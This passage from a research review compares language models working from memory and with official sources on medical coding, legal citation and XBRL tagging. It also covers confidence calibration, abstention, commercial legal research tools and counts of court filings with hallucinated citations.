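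The accounting tests largely leave out errors that can only be found by reading the filing, which are the ones that matter most for term confusion. If the manufacturer with a small bank tags its $80 million of interest as InterestExpenseDebt, the sign is right and the totals still add up, so the filing can pass the arithmetic checks. Every case in FinAuditing and *Herculean* began with a filing that one of the committee's rules had flagged, so neither tests whether a model would notice this error. Researchers could plant such errors, much as Liu and colleagues altered quotations. They would take a filing that experts had checked and replace a tag with a neighbouring one that has the same data type, balance and period, so that only the notes would reveal the error.

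LePhantomCite does include misstated holdings, which can be found only by reading. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of them. The number of correctly stated holdings it wrongly flagged is unknown, because the models' reports don't include the type of error, but a rough calculation suggests it may be large. The test passages contain about 330 errors, so GPT-5's recall and precision imply around 300 false alarms. Only 31 of these were for real citations missing from CourtListener. Many of the others probably concern quotations and holdings, where the agent had the opinion available and misjudged whether the brief had described it correctly.

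## Comparisons with and without the official source

To find out whether an official source reduces confident errors, a researcher can run the same model on the same documents twice, once from memory and once with the source, but must count right answers, invented identifiers and valid but wrong identifiers each time. Few studies do all of this. In those that come closest, access to the official list removed nearly all invented identifiers. Valid but wrong identifiers fell by about half for one model in a test of ICD-10-CM coding, but seem to have multiplied in a test with SNOMED CT.

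### SNOMED CT codes from memory and from a search

Born and colleagues used a set of 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of them reserved for testing. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to label the medical phrases in each note with SNOMED CT concepts, in four settings:

- End-to-end: the model received only the note and returned a code for each phrase, with the phrase's position counted in characters.
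- Mention: the model quoted each phrase and said which occurrence it meant, such as the third "hypertension", and a program worked out the position.
- Exact phrases: the model received the positions of all the phrases in the answer key and only had to supply the codes.
- Retrieval: the model listed the phrases, a search returned five candidate concepts for each, and the model picked one.

Only the retrieval setting gave the models access to SNOMED CT. In the other three settings, 11 to 19 per cent of all the codes they wrote were invented. The range rises to 19 to 55 per cent when each distinct code is counted once, because real codes recur and most invented ones do not. For example, if a model writes 85 real codes that cover only 30 concepts and 15 different invented codes, then 15 per cent of all its codes are invented, but 33 per cent of its distinct codes are (15 of 45). The study's introduction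 gives the higher range, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients' codes are fictitious needs the lower one.

Some of these codes are valid in another system. GPT-5.2 labelled MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, as 787-2. This is the correct code in LOINC, a separate code set for laboratory measurements, but it fails a look-up in SNOMED CT.

In the exact-phrase setting, codes can be sorted into right, invented, and valid but wrong. Of every 100 codes that Claude Opus 4.6 assigned, about 45 were right, 14 were invented and 41 were valid but wrong. A look-up would have caught only the invented codes, about a quarter of its errors. GPT-5.2 did worse, with 30 right, 14 invented and 56 valid but wrong. Claude's figure of 41 may be somewhat too high. Models count characters badly, as the end-to-end setting showed, so a model that misjudged a position may have coded the phrase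 next to it.

Retrieval nearly eliminated the invented codes, but precision and recall also fell. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each, for "foot drop" and "leptomeningeal enhancement". The table compares retrieval with the mention setting, the best of the settings in which the models had to find the phrases themselves and produce the codes from memory.

| Model | Invented, from memory | Invented, with retrieval | Precision, from memory | Precision, with retrieval | Recall, from memory | Recall, with retrieval |
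|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 0.003% | 68% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 0.003% | 72% | 20% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 0% | 72% | 16% | 45% | 23% |

The answer key for the test notes has 24,087 labels, so the number of codes each model wrote can be calculated from its precision and recall. Working from memory, Opus wrote about 19,500 codes, of which 13,300 were right, 2,100 were invented and 4,000 were valid but wrong. With retrieval it wrote about 30,100, of which 6,100 were right, one was invented and 24,000 were valid but wrong. On these figures, retrieval removed 2,100 invented codes, which a look-up would have caught, but added 20,000 valid but wrong codes, which a look-up would have missed. Yu's hospital coding system, which invented no codes but got 12 per cent wrong, is a much milder case of the same pattern.

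Part of the increase comes from the number of phrases the model lists. When it must recall a code for each phrase, it may list only the phrases it can code. In the retrieval setting, it listed the phrases first and then received five candidates for each.

### Doubts about the fall in precision

Other scores from the same experiment make the fall look less certain. From memory, Opus apparently gave the right code for 55 per cent of the labels when it had to find the phrases itself, but only 45 per cent when it was given their positions. This is odd, because having to find the phrases makes the task harder. The confusion over positions may explain it. Or the precision and recall for the mention setting may count a correctly found phrase even when its code is wrong, in which case the 68 per cent is not comparable with the 20 per cent.

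The study's main score also moved in the opposite direction. Retrieval raised it for all three models, from 9.0 to 14.6 per cent for Opus, from 4.8 to 14.1 for Sonnet and from 5.4 to 11.7 for GPT-5.2. For each concept, the official scoring program divides the number of characters labelled with that concept in both the model's output and the key by the number labelled in either. It then averages over all concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one. Memory may be better for common concepts and search for rare ones.

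The search was weak. It returned only five candidates, and it compared only the phrase, not the rest of the note, with the official full names. Many of the phrases are abbreviations such as MCV and RDW, which have little in common with the full names. Born and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they wanted to study invented codes, and did not try to improve the search. Even a model that always chose well among the five would therefore score badly, as follows from the earlier formula c × s.

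To make the answer key, Born and colleagues relabelled the notes with a program that their employer, Emtelligent, sells for labelling medical text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the new labels, and it removed 13 per cent of them. They acknowledge that this favours their own product, which reached a precision of 92 per cent. This bias should matter less for the comparison between memory and retrieval, since both were scored against the same key, but it could make every language model look worse than it is.

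After training on the relabelled notes, KIRI, an open program that matches phrases against a dictionary, invented no codes and had a precision of 77 per cent on the same test. A system can therefore use only codes from the official list without losing accuracy. The retrieval result is much stronger evidence against a particular search with five candidates than against grounding in general.

### The same hospital notes with and without official tools

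Yock and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on ICD-10-CM. Three models coded the same 150 discharge summaries twice, once with the nine official look-up tools and once from memory, using the same prompt and scoring. With the tools, Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 13 to 32 per cent on rare codes, from 25 to 47 per cent on uncommon ones and from 54 to 67 per cent on common ones. Its recall rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

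These figures also show whether the tools removed only invented codes. Yock and colleagues sorted wrong codes by how often each code occurs in the hospital's training records. A code that occurs there more than 100 times must be real, so every wrong code in the uncommon and common groups is a valid one. The table gives approximate totals for the 150 notes, calculated from the published precision and recall.

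| Model | Right codes, from memory | Right codes, with tools | Wrong codes known to be real, from memory | Wrong codes known to be real, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 950 | 1,060 | 1,240 | 640 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 880 | 1,010 | 920 | 790 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1,000 | 980 | 920 | 740 |

Valid but wrong codes fell for all three models, by about half for Opus, so the tools did more than filter out invented codes.

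A hospital could instead let the model code from memory and then delete every code that is not on the official list. That is cheaper, so the tools need to do better than this method. Any invented codes would be counted among the rare codes, where Opus gave about 520 wrong codes from memory. Even if all of these were invented and deleted, its 1,240 other errors would remain. Opus made only about 840 errors in total with the tools, so it does better with them however many codes it invented. For GLM-5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the better method depends on how many of the wrong rare codes were invented. Qwen made about 1,030 errors with the tools, and would make at least 920 from memory after the invented codes were deleted. The tools therefore give fewer errors only if more than about 110 of its 520 wrong rare codes were real. That seems likely, but the published figures do not show how many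 were.

The tools helped least where models already recalled the codes well. On common codes, Qwen's F1 was 0.57 without the tools and 0.55 with them. The tools helped most with codes for how and where an accident happened, which the guidelines require but a model may not recall when reading a note. Opus found 3 per cent of the common codes for injuries and accidents from memory and 24 per cent with the tools.

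One of the notes shows how the official material helps and what kind of error remains. The patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a discharge diagnosis of "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Opus looked up the guidelines, which tell coders to treat two inpatient diagnoses joined by "vs" as if both were confirmed, and correctly assigned both codes. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, which appeared only in the medical history. The test marked that code wrong because the hospital had not assigned it, although Yock and colleagues consider the choice defensible.

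The comparison is limited by its answer key, which consists of one hospital's codes and has the gaps common to such codes. With the tools, Opus also made an average of 64 tool calls per note, which gave it many more chances to reconsider, so some of its improvement may come from the extra work rather than from access to the list.

### Rules in the prompt

Dahl's experiment with the Bluebook gave a model the rules of an official system instead of a list of its entries. The experiment used 866 tasks of 16 kinds, taken from workbooks for law students and practitioners. Without the rules, five models from 2024 and 2025 produced the exact citation in 69 to 74 per cent of the tasks. Their average accuracy was 96 per cent for volume, reporter and page, but only 10 per cent for statutes cited from an online database.

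Dahl then put the entire Indigo Book, a free restatement of the Bluebook's rules, into the prompt of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's score rose from 71 to 77 per cent. Its errors fell from about 250 to about 200, so about four fifths of them remained even though the prompt contained the rule for each case. The gains were largest for statutes, books and articles, and signals, which are words such as "see" that show how strongly a source supports a point.

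The rules are about 90,000 tokens long, and finding the few that apply to a citation may be as hard as applying them. Dahl tested only one model with the rules and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. The answers came from Bluebook workbooks and the rules from the Indigo Book, so a model that followed the rules it was given would be marked wrong wherever the two differ. A newer model that reasons before answering might gain more from having the rules.

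Most of the errors would not mislead anyone, since a reader could still find the source, but a few would. One model shortened "*rev'd on other grounds*" to "*rev'd*", which wrongly suggests that the higher court rejected the point for which a lawyer cites the case. Many tasks required the model to return only the missing part of the citation, without explanation, so it could not express doubt. Because the rules don't include a list of real cases, the experiment can't show whether grounding prevents models from inventing them. Commercial legal research tools, which search a database of decisions before they answer, provide a closer test of that.

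Dahl also tested how much of the score without the rules came from memory by replacing the page numbers of real cases with random ones. Three of the five models did worse on the altered cases, which suggests that they had relied partly on memorised citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do worse, so its six-point gain is probably a fair measure of what the rules added.

### When the text already uses the official wording

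*Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* (Kwan, 2024), a reply to the Mount Sinai study of coding from memory, reports the most optimistic result for grounding. Kwan gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions of 100 ICD-10-CM codes. On its own, the model got 6 codes right. When a search of the official code file returned the 15 closest codes for each description and GPT-3.5 chose one, it got all 100 right.

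The printed examples explain the perfect score. They include "Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela", which is the official description word for word. A search for an official description among official descriptions will nearly always rank the right one first. Ma and colleagues' searches with the official wording of XBRL concepts did so well for the same reason. Kwan acknowledges that real notes are harder and that a perfect score on 100 items raises questions about how varied those items are.

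Later tests gave lower scores as the text moved away from the official wording. On the run-together descriptions that Cohen and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 with an index reached an F1 of 0.70. On real discharge summaries, with the tools that Yock and colleagues supplied, the same model reached 0.35 on rare codes and 0.58 on common ones. Kwan's experiment is best read as proof that a model can pick the right entry when the search makes it easy to see.

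An early example in accounting is XBRL-Agent, which Han and colleagues built in 2024 to answer questions about company filings. According to *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024), its questions involve explaining XBRL terms, finding information and figures in particular reports, and doing financial arithmetic. The challenge reused these questions and added 50 that require the tag for an item in the basic financial statements and 50 that require a financial ratio written in tags.

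A model that is given the filing can still misread it. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes several attempts to have GPT-4o calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets for 2023, the ratio of profit to total assets, from the company's XBRL file. Each figure in such a file points to a "context", which gives its period. GPT-4o wrote a program that looked for contexts named after dates, but the file numbered them c-1, c-2 and so on, so the program found nothing. In another attempt the program could read the file, but GPT-4o failed to identify the context for the 2023 profit. When the researchers pasted in only the income statement and the balance sheet, GPT-4o gave the right ratio but misread the contexts and values of total assets, errors that a test scoring only the ratio would have missed.

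### Checking the answer afterwards

Comparisons of grounded and ungrounded systems usually change several things at once. The grounded system may have a better search, a second model that checks the answer, and more time. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) separated the effect of checking from the effect of search by giving every system the same search results. The task was answering questions about company reports, not choosing tags.

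FinGround splits each answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as figures, dates and calculated values. It then compares each claim with the passages and table cells that the search returned. If an answer gives a gross margin of 62.4 per cent, FinGround finds revenue and cost in the tables and recalculates the margin. A model then rewrites any claim that the evidence contradicts or that has no evidence, and adds a citation.

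The table gives the results on FinQA, a set of questions about the earnings reports of large American companies.

| System | Unsupported claims | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround, with the same search and claim checking | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Better search removed about two fifths of the unsupported claims, and checking removed about two thirds of the rest. The share of right answers barely changed, and was slightly lower with checking. This may be because each answer contains several claims, and checking mostly corrects those other than the final figure.

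Guo and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged claims instead of rewriting them. The share of unsupported claims stayed at 3.6 per cent, but the share of right answers fell to 70.2 per cent, presumably because some answers lost the figure the question asked for. This is similar to a look-up that replaces invented codes with blanks, except that deletion sometimes removed an answer that rewriting would have corrected.

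The checker found 90 per cent of unsupported claims overall, but only 71 per cent of wrong values within 5 per cent of the true one. The wrong figures that remain after checking are therefore more likely to be close to the true ones, which makes them harder for a reader to notice.

Some of the measured gain may come from the scoring, because GPT-4o labelled the checker's training examples and also split the answers into claims for the evaluation. Three financial experts independently labelled 200 examples and mostly agreed with GPT-4o (kappa 0.87), which makes a serious distortion less likely. Guo and colleagues also note that "supported" only means consistent with the retrieved source. If a company tagged or reported a figure wrongly, the check passes an answer that repeats the mistake.

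### Training on financial text

Developers sometimes train a model further on documents from a field, hoping it will make fewer mistakes there. Li and Liu (2026) show in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* that this can make a model much more likely to invent figures. They had three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, summarise 240 financial passages and counted the summaries that contained an amount of money not found in the passage.

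| Version | All passages | Passages without amounts | Passages with amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| After 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| After a further 500 questions on accounting and 2,000 calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The abstract gives 98 per cent for the last version, but the detailed results consistently show about 91 per cent. Most of the 11.7 per cent for the original model comes from an error in the counting program, which flagged real amounts that the model had copied from company reports.

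The trained models repeated the same phrases whatever the passage was about. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97 per cent of the summaries by the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37 per cent. The version with extra training put "USD 1011 million" into half of its summaries. Because the summaries sounded professional, any invented cash flow in them was a confident error.

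Li and Liu tested whether the amount of training alone caused the difference. A version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing invented amounts in 64.6 per cent of its summaries, a smaller share than the version trained on 1,000. Part of that drop occurred because this version often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room to invent anything. But a version trained on the same number of examples, with accounting questions and calculations included, invented amounts in 90.8 per cent of its summaries, so the type of example mattered. A version trained only on calculations did improve at arithmetic, getting 32 per cent of 50 problems right to within 1 per cent, compared with none for the original. Poor arithmetic evidently did not cause the invented amounts in the summaries.

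The experiment used one small model and mostly artificial training examples, and the recurring amounts probably reflect those examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on financial text always has this effect. In medical coding, Claude 3 Haiku improved when Yuan and colleagues trained it on coded notes. But the two trained versions of Mistral replaced figures from the source passage with different ones, even though every version had the passage in its prompt.

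### Abstention when the search fails

Kwan's test and the SNOMED CT, ICD-10-CM and Bluebook comparisons count errors but don't record how certain the model was, so their results don't distinguish a wrong code chosen with high confidence from one chosen narrowly over another candidate. Few trials measure confidence or abstention both before and after grounding, and those few use general or medical questions with no official taxonomy.

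The best evidence on abstention with an official code set comes from *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), the Brazilian test in which models chose codes for 437 phrases from search results. The prompt told the models to return an empty answer if no result was good enough. With the search results in the prompt, almost no model invented codes, apart from the smallest. But the models struggled to leave the answer blank when the right code was missing, which de Almeida and colleagues describe as overconfidence.

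The published precision and recall are exact enough to recover the counts, which the table gives for lists of ten search results. The last column applies the penalty rule from Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 0.75, which deducts 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No usable code | F1 | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first search result | 294 | 143 | 0 | 0.80 | −135 |
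| Llama 3 70B | 297 | 125 | 15 | 0.82 | −78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 316 | 76 | 45 | 0.86 | 88 |
| o3 | 326 | 75 | 36 | 0.87 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 254 | 57 | 126 | 0.77 | 83 |

GPT-4o has the lowest F1 in the table, below even the rule of taking the first result, but it gives the fewest wrong codes. Under the penalty, it does about as well as GPT-4.5. Llama 3 70B has a higher F1 than GPT-4o but gives more than twice as many wrong codes.

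For roughly 30 of the 437 phrases, the right code was not among the ten results. Llama 3 70B gave a code anyway for 29 of them, o3 for 19, GPT-4.5 for 15 and GPT-4o for 8. But GPT-4o also left about 100 phrases blank when the right code was on the list. No model in the table was good at both abstaining when the right code was missing and answering when it was listed. These counts cover only answers given with search results, so they do not show whether the results made the models more or less likely to abstain than when answering from memory.

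In general question answering, *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstained less when they had retrieved documents. When the documents did not contain enough information to answer, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT in such cases, but also answered fewer questions correctly.

### Confidence before and after retrieval

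Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured a model's confidence on short-answer factual questions by asking each question 16 times and taking the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer. They evaluated this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better.

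| Documents in the prompt | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |

One relevant document among ten made the models' confidence far more accurate. Ten irrelevant documents made it less accurate than no documents did, and the models became strongly overconfident. They also refused questions that they could answer correctly without documents. Other ways of measuring confidence gave less consistent results. When Llama stated its confidence as a number along with its answer, its score (lower is better) improved from 0.445 without documents to 0.139 even with ten irrelevant ones.

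Zhou and colleagues chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning. Similarly, a search for XBRL tags that misses the right concept returns others that resemble it, and in *FinTagging* the search missed the right concept for two thirds of the figures. If models react to lists of tags as they do to documents, grounding would make their confidence more trustworthy where the search succeeds and less trustworthy where it fails. Nobody appears to have tested this with an official taxonomy.

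*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that documents made less difference on medical questions. The calibration error of Llama 2 70B, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.12 without documents and between 0.12 and 0.14 with them in one prompt layout. Llama 2 is an old model, and the questions were multiple-choice, which is closer to choosing from a short list of codes than to answering open questions.

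Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of training a model to refuse. Training it to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong made it refuse even more questions that it could have answered. Including relevant and irrelevant documents in the training examples reduced these unnecessary refusals. But better refusals did not reliably bring better-calibrated confidence or more right answers.

*CalibraRL* (2026) treats right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate outcomes when a model has documents. It measures confidence as the average probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. This takes little compute because it needs only one answer, but it works badly for codes. Suppose that a model writes E11.22 in four pieces and is 99 per cent sure of each of the first three, but only 50 per cent sure that the last should be 22. The average is 87 per cent, although the code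 has only about an even chance of being right. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 49 per cent, which is much closer. In medical coding the doubt often lies in the last characters, so the average would overstate the model's certainty about the codes that are easiest to confuse.

A coding agent's searches may also give some indication of how certain it is. Yock and colleagues found that their models tended to come across right codes earlier in a session than wrong ones. The difference was statistically clear but small. For Claude Opus 4.6, a randomly chosen right code came before a randomly chosen wrong one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relation. This relation is too weak for deciding which codes to accept, but it could help a reviewer choose which to read first. It would also be easy to extend existing tests with and without the official list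 by asking a model for the same code several times and counting how often its answers agree, as Zhou and colleagues did.

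## What has been observed in professional use

The evidence so far comes from models and search tools that researchers set up themselves, whereas professionals use finished products on questions that nobody designed as a test. The clearest evidence on professional use comes from law, because researchers have tested the commercial tools and judges publish decisions about bad citations.

### Commercial legal research tools

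LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they launched three tools that each search their maker's own legal material, then use a language model to write an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that searching first reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

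In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions with an outside body beforehand, so they could not later keep only those on which the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a later court had overruled a case. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team put the questions to the tools between March and May 2024, and also to GPT-4, which answered from memory.

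Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, and misgrounded if it was true but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is properly grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues count both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They call an answer incomplete if the tool refused or was right without citing anything.

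The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of these two tools' improvement came from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases, which explains why it so often failed to answer.

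Leaving a question unanswered is still better than answering it wrongly. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, each wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75. Ask Practical Law AI would then score about −35 out of 100 and Westlaw's tool −57, although Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI. Only Lexis+ AI would score above zero, at 14.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, 1.6 times the 219-word average for Lexis+ AI, and contained hallucinations about twice as often. Length may account for much of this gap, because a longer answer has more statements that can be false and one false statement is enough to fail it. The grading also involved judgment. A fourth expert regraded 48 answers without knowing the original grades and agreed on 85 per cent of them (kappa 0.77).

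The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than the comparison among the three tools because the prompt instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This probably made it less likely to express uncertainty and made the commercial tools look better by comparison.

### How a real citation can mislead

One question concerned the constitutional test for abortion restrictions. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. A look-up would find *Reynolds* under the right name, and a citator would show it as good law because no court has overturned it, but it describes *Casey* as it stood at the time. A program could still have caught the error by running the citator on every case named in the answer, including *Casey*.

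Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. The citation is real, current and relevant, so only a reader who opens the opinion will notice the error. Of the ten hallucinations by Westlaw's tool that Magesh and colleagues print, nine misdescribe real decisions and one invents a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. They chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error, so the ratio does not show how often each kind occurs.

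Lexis+ AI confused two legal terms with similar names, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), which quotes the study. When it had to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term for a kind of seriously bad conduct. InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt also look alike, but an accountant can choose between them using the definitions in the US GAAP taxonomy. No official list defines the two legal terms side by side.

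Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would count as providing "hallucination-free" citations, because the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise objects to tests that check only whether a cited authority exists, and proposes judging whether it justifies the claim.

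### Tests of newer products

The products in the Stanford test are now more than two years old. According to LLRX, the test did not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), and each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

The closest thing to a later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 American research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions for comparison. Half of the score was for accuracy, meaning a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of each other. In a press release, Alexi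 reports 80 per cent accuracy for its own product and 71 per cent for the lawyers.

These results suggest that good tools now answer research questions at least as accurately as lawyers who work without AI. But at 80 per cent accuracy, one in five answers is still wrong, and the scores don't show how many of the wrong answers cited real cases that don't support them.

The choice of products also matters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withhold their results, the published scores probably favour products that did well. The Stanford team avoided this by testing the tools without giving the companies a say.

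Courts have begun to encounter these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of mistakes by a research tool that uses retrieval.

### Counts of court filings

The best-known incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

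Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Is Bad At Bluebooking (Part 988)* gives his total as 129 on June 1 of that year. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 2,334 in late November.

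Charlotin counts court decisions, not individual citations. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and he also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Mata* is one entry, although he lists ten invented cases and seven misdescribed ones in it.

The Princeton compilation by Liu and colleagues had more than 1,000 filings in May 2026, but it includes Charlotin's data, so the two totals cannot be added together. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate British list, which he reports reached 100 cases in October, some of them only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

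Researchers disagree about whether filings with invented citations are still increasing. Liu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their number was growing steadily and that the problem was not yet correcting itself. Robert reports Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered".

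The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Princeton graph shows a running total, which can only rise, and ends before the quarterly figures began to fall.

The fall is also probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some cases late. Subtracting the four quarters from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter and about half of the second gives roughly 1,630 by the middle of May, but the database held only 1,455 then. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, about 175 cases must have been added later. Late additions could raise the figures for the third and fourth quarters too, but they are unlikely to erase the whole decline, since the fourth quarter is on course for only about 200 cases.

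### What the counts leave out

A case enters Charlotin's database only if somebody noticed the error and a court wrote about it. He says he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. An invented case is easy to notice, because an opponent who looks it up finds nothing. A real case cited for a point it does not support is much less likely to lead to a decision about AI.

Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist, although the cases were real. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so a text search of the opinions would no longer have exposed the errors. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had rules on using AI and had trained more than 200 staff. The court did not penalize the firm but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

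People caught with AI errors in legal briefs were most often using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). This could mean that research tools with their own case databases are safer, or that their errors are harder to spot, since Magesh and colleagues found many errors that cited real decisions. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

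Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, so the people caught are not typical of the profession either. People who represent themselves often have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, which makes them less able to check what a chatbot gives them.

The 2,334 cases also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Use is clearly common. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Even if every case in Charlotin's database were among them, they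 would make up less than 0.4 per cent. That figure is an upper limit on the share of cases in which federal courts have been seen to discuss the problem, and is little guide to how often the problem occurs.

Invented references have been counted better in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Because the 111 million references cover several years, at least 1.3 in every 1,000 references from 2025 were invented. Moderators of preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A court system could estimate its own rate of invented cases by drawing filings at random and looking up every citation, but people would still have to read the opinions to find misdescribed cases.

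### A wrong title on a real article

In 2025, a group of music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics disagreed with the company about how many records of users' conversations with its model Claude it had to hand over. In the *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, proposed a random sample of 1 million records. Her calculation allowed a relative margin of error of 25 per cent, meaning an estimate could be off by a quarter of its own size. She called this margin "widely accepted" for very rare events and supported it with a footnote.

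The first source in the footnote was "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", attributed to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel in the journal *American Statistician*, but no such article exists. At a hearing on May 13, the publishers' lawyers told the judge that the two had never worked together.

Two days later Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that a colleague at the law firm Latham & Watkins had found a suitable article through Google, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors.

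The firm's staff then checked the citation by hand. They read the linked article, judged that it supported Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting step. One was the author "Lower Windward Environmental LLC", which should have been Windward Environmental. "Lower" may have come from the title of the company's report, which was about the Lower Duwamish Waterway.

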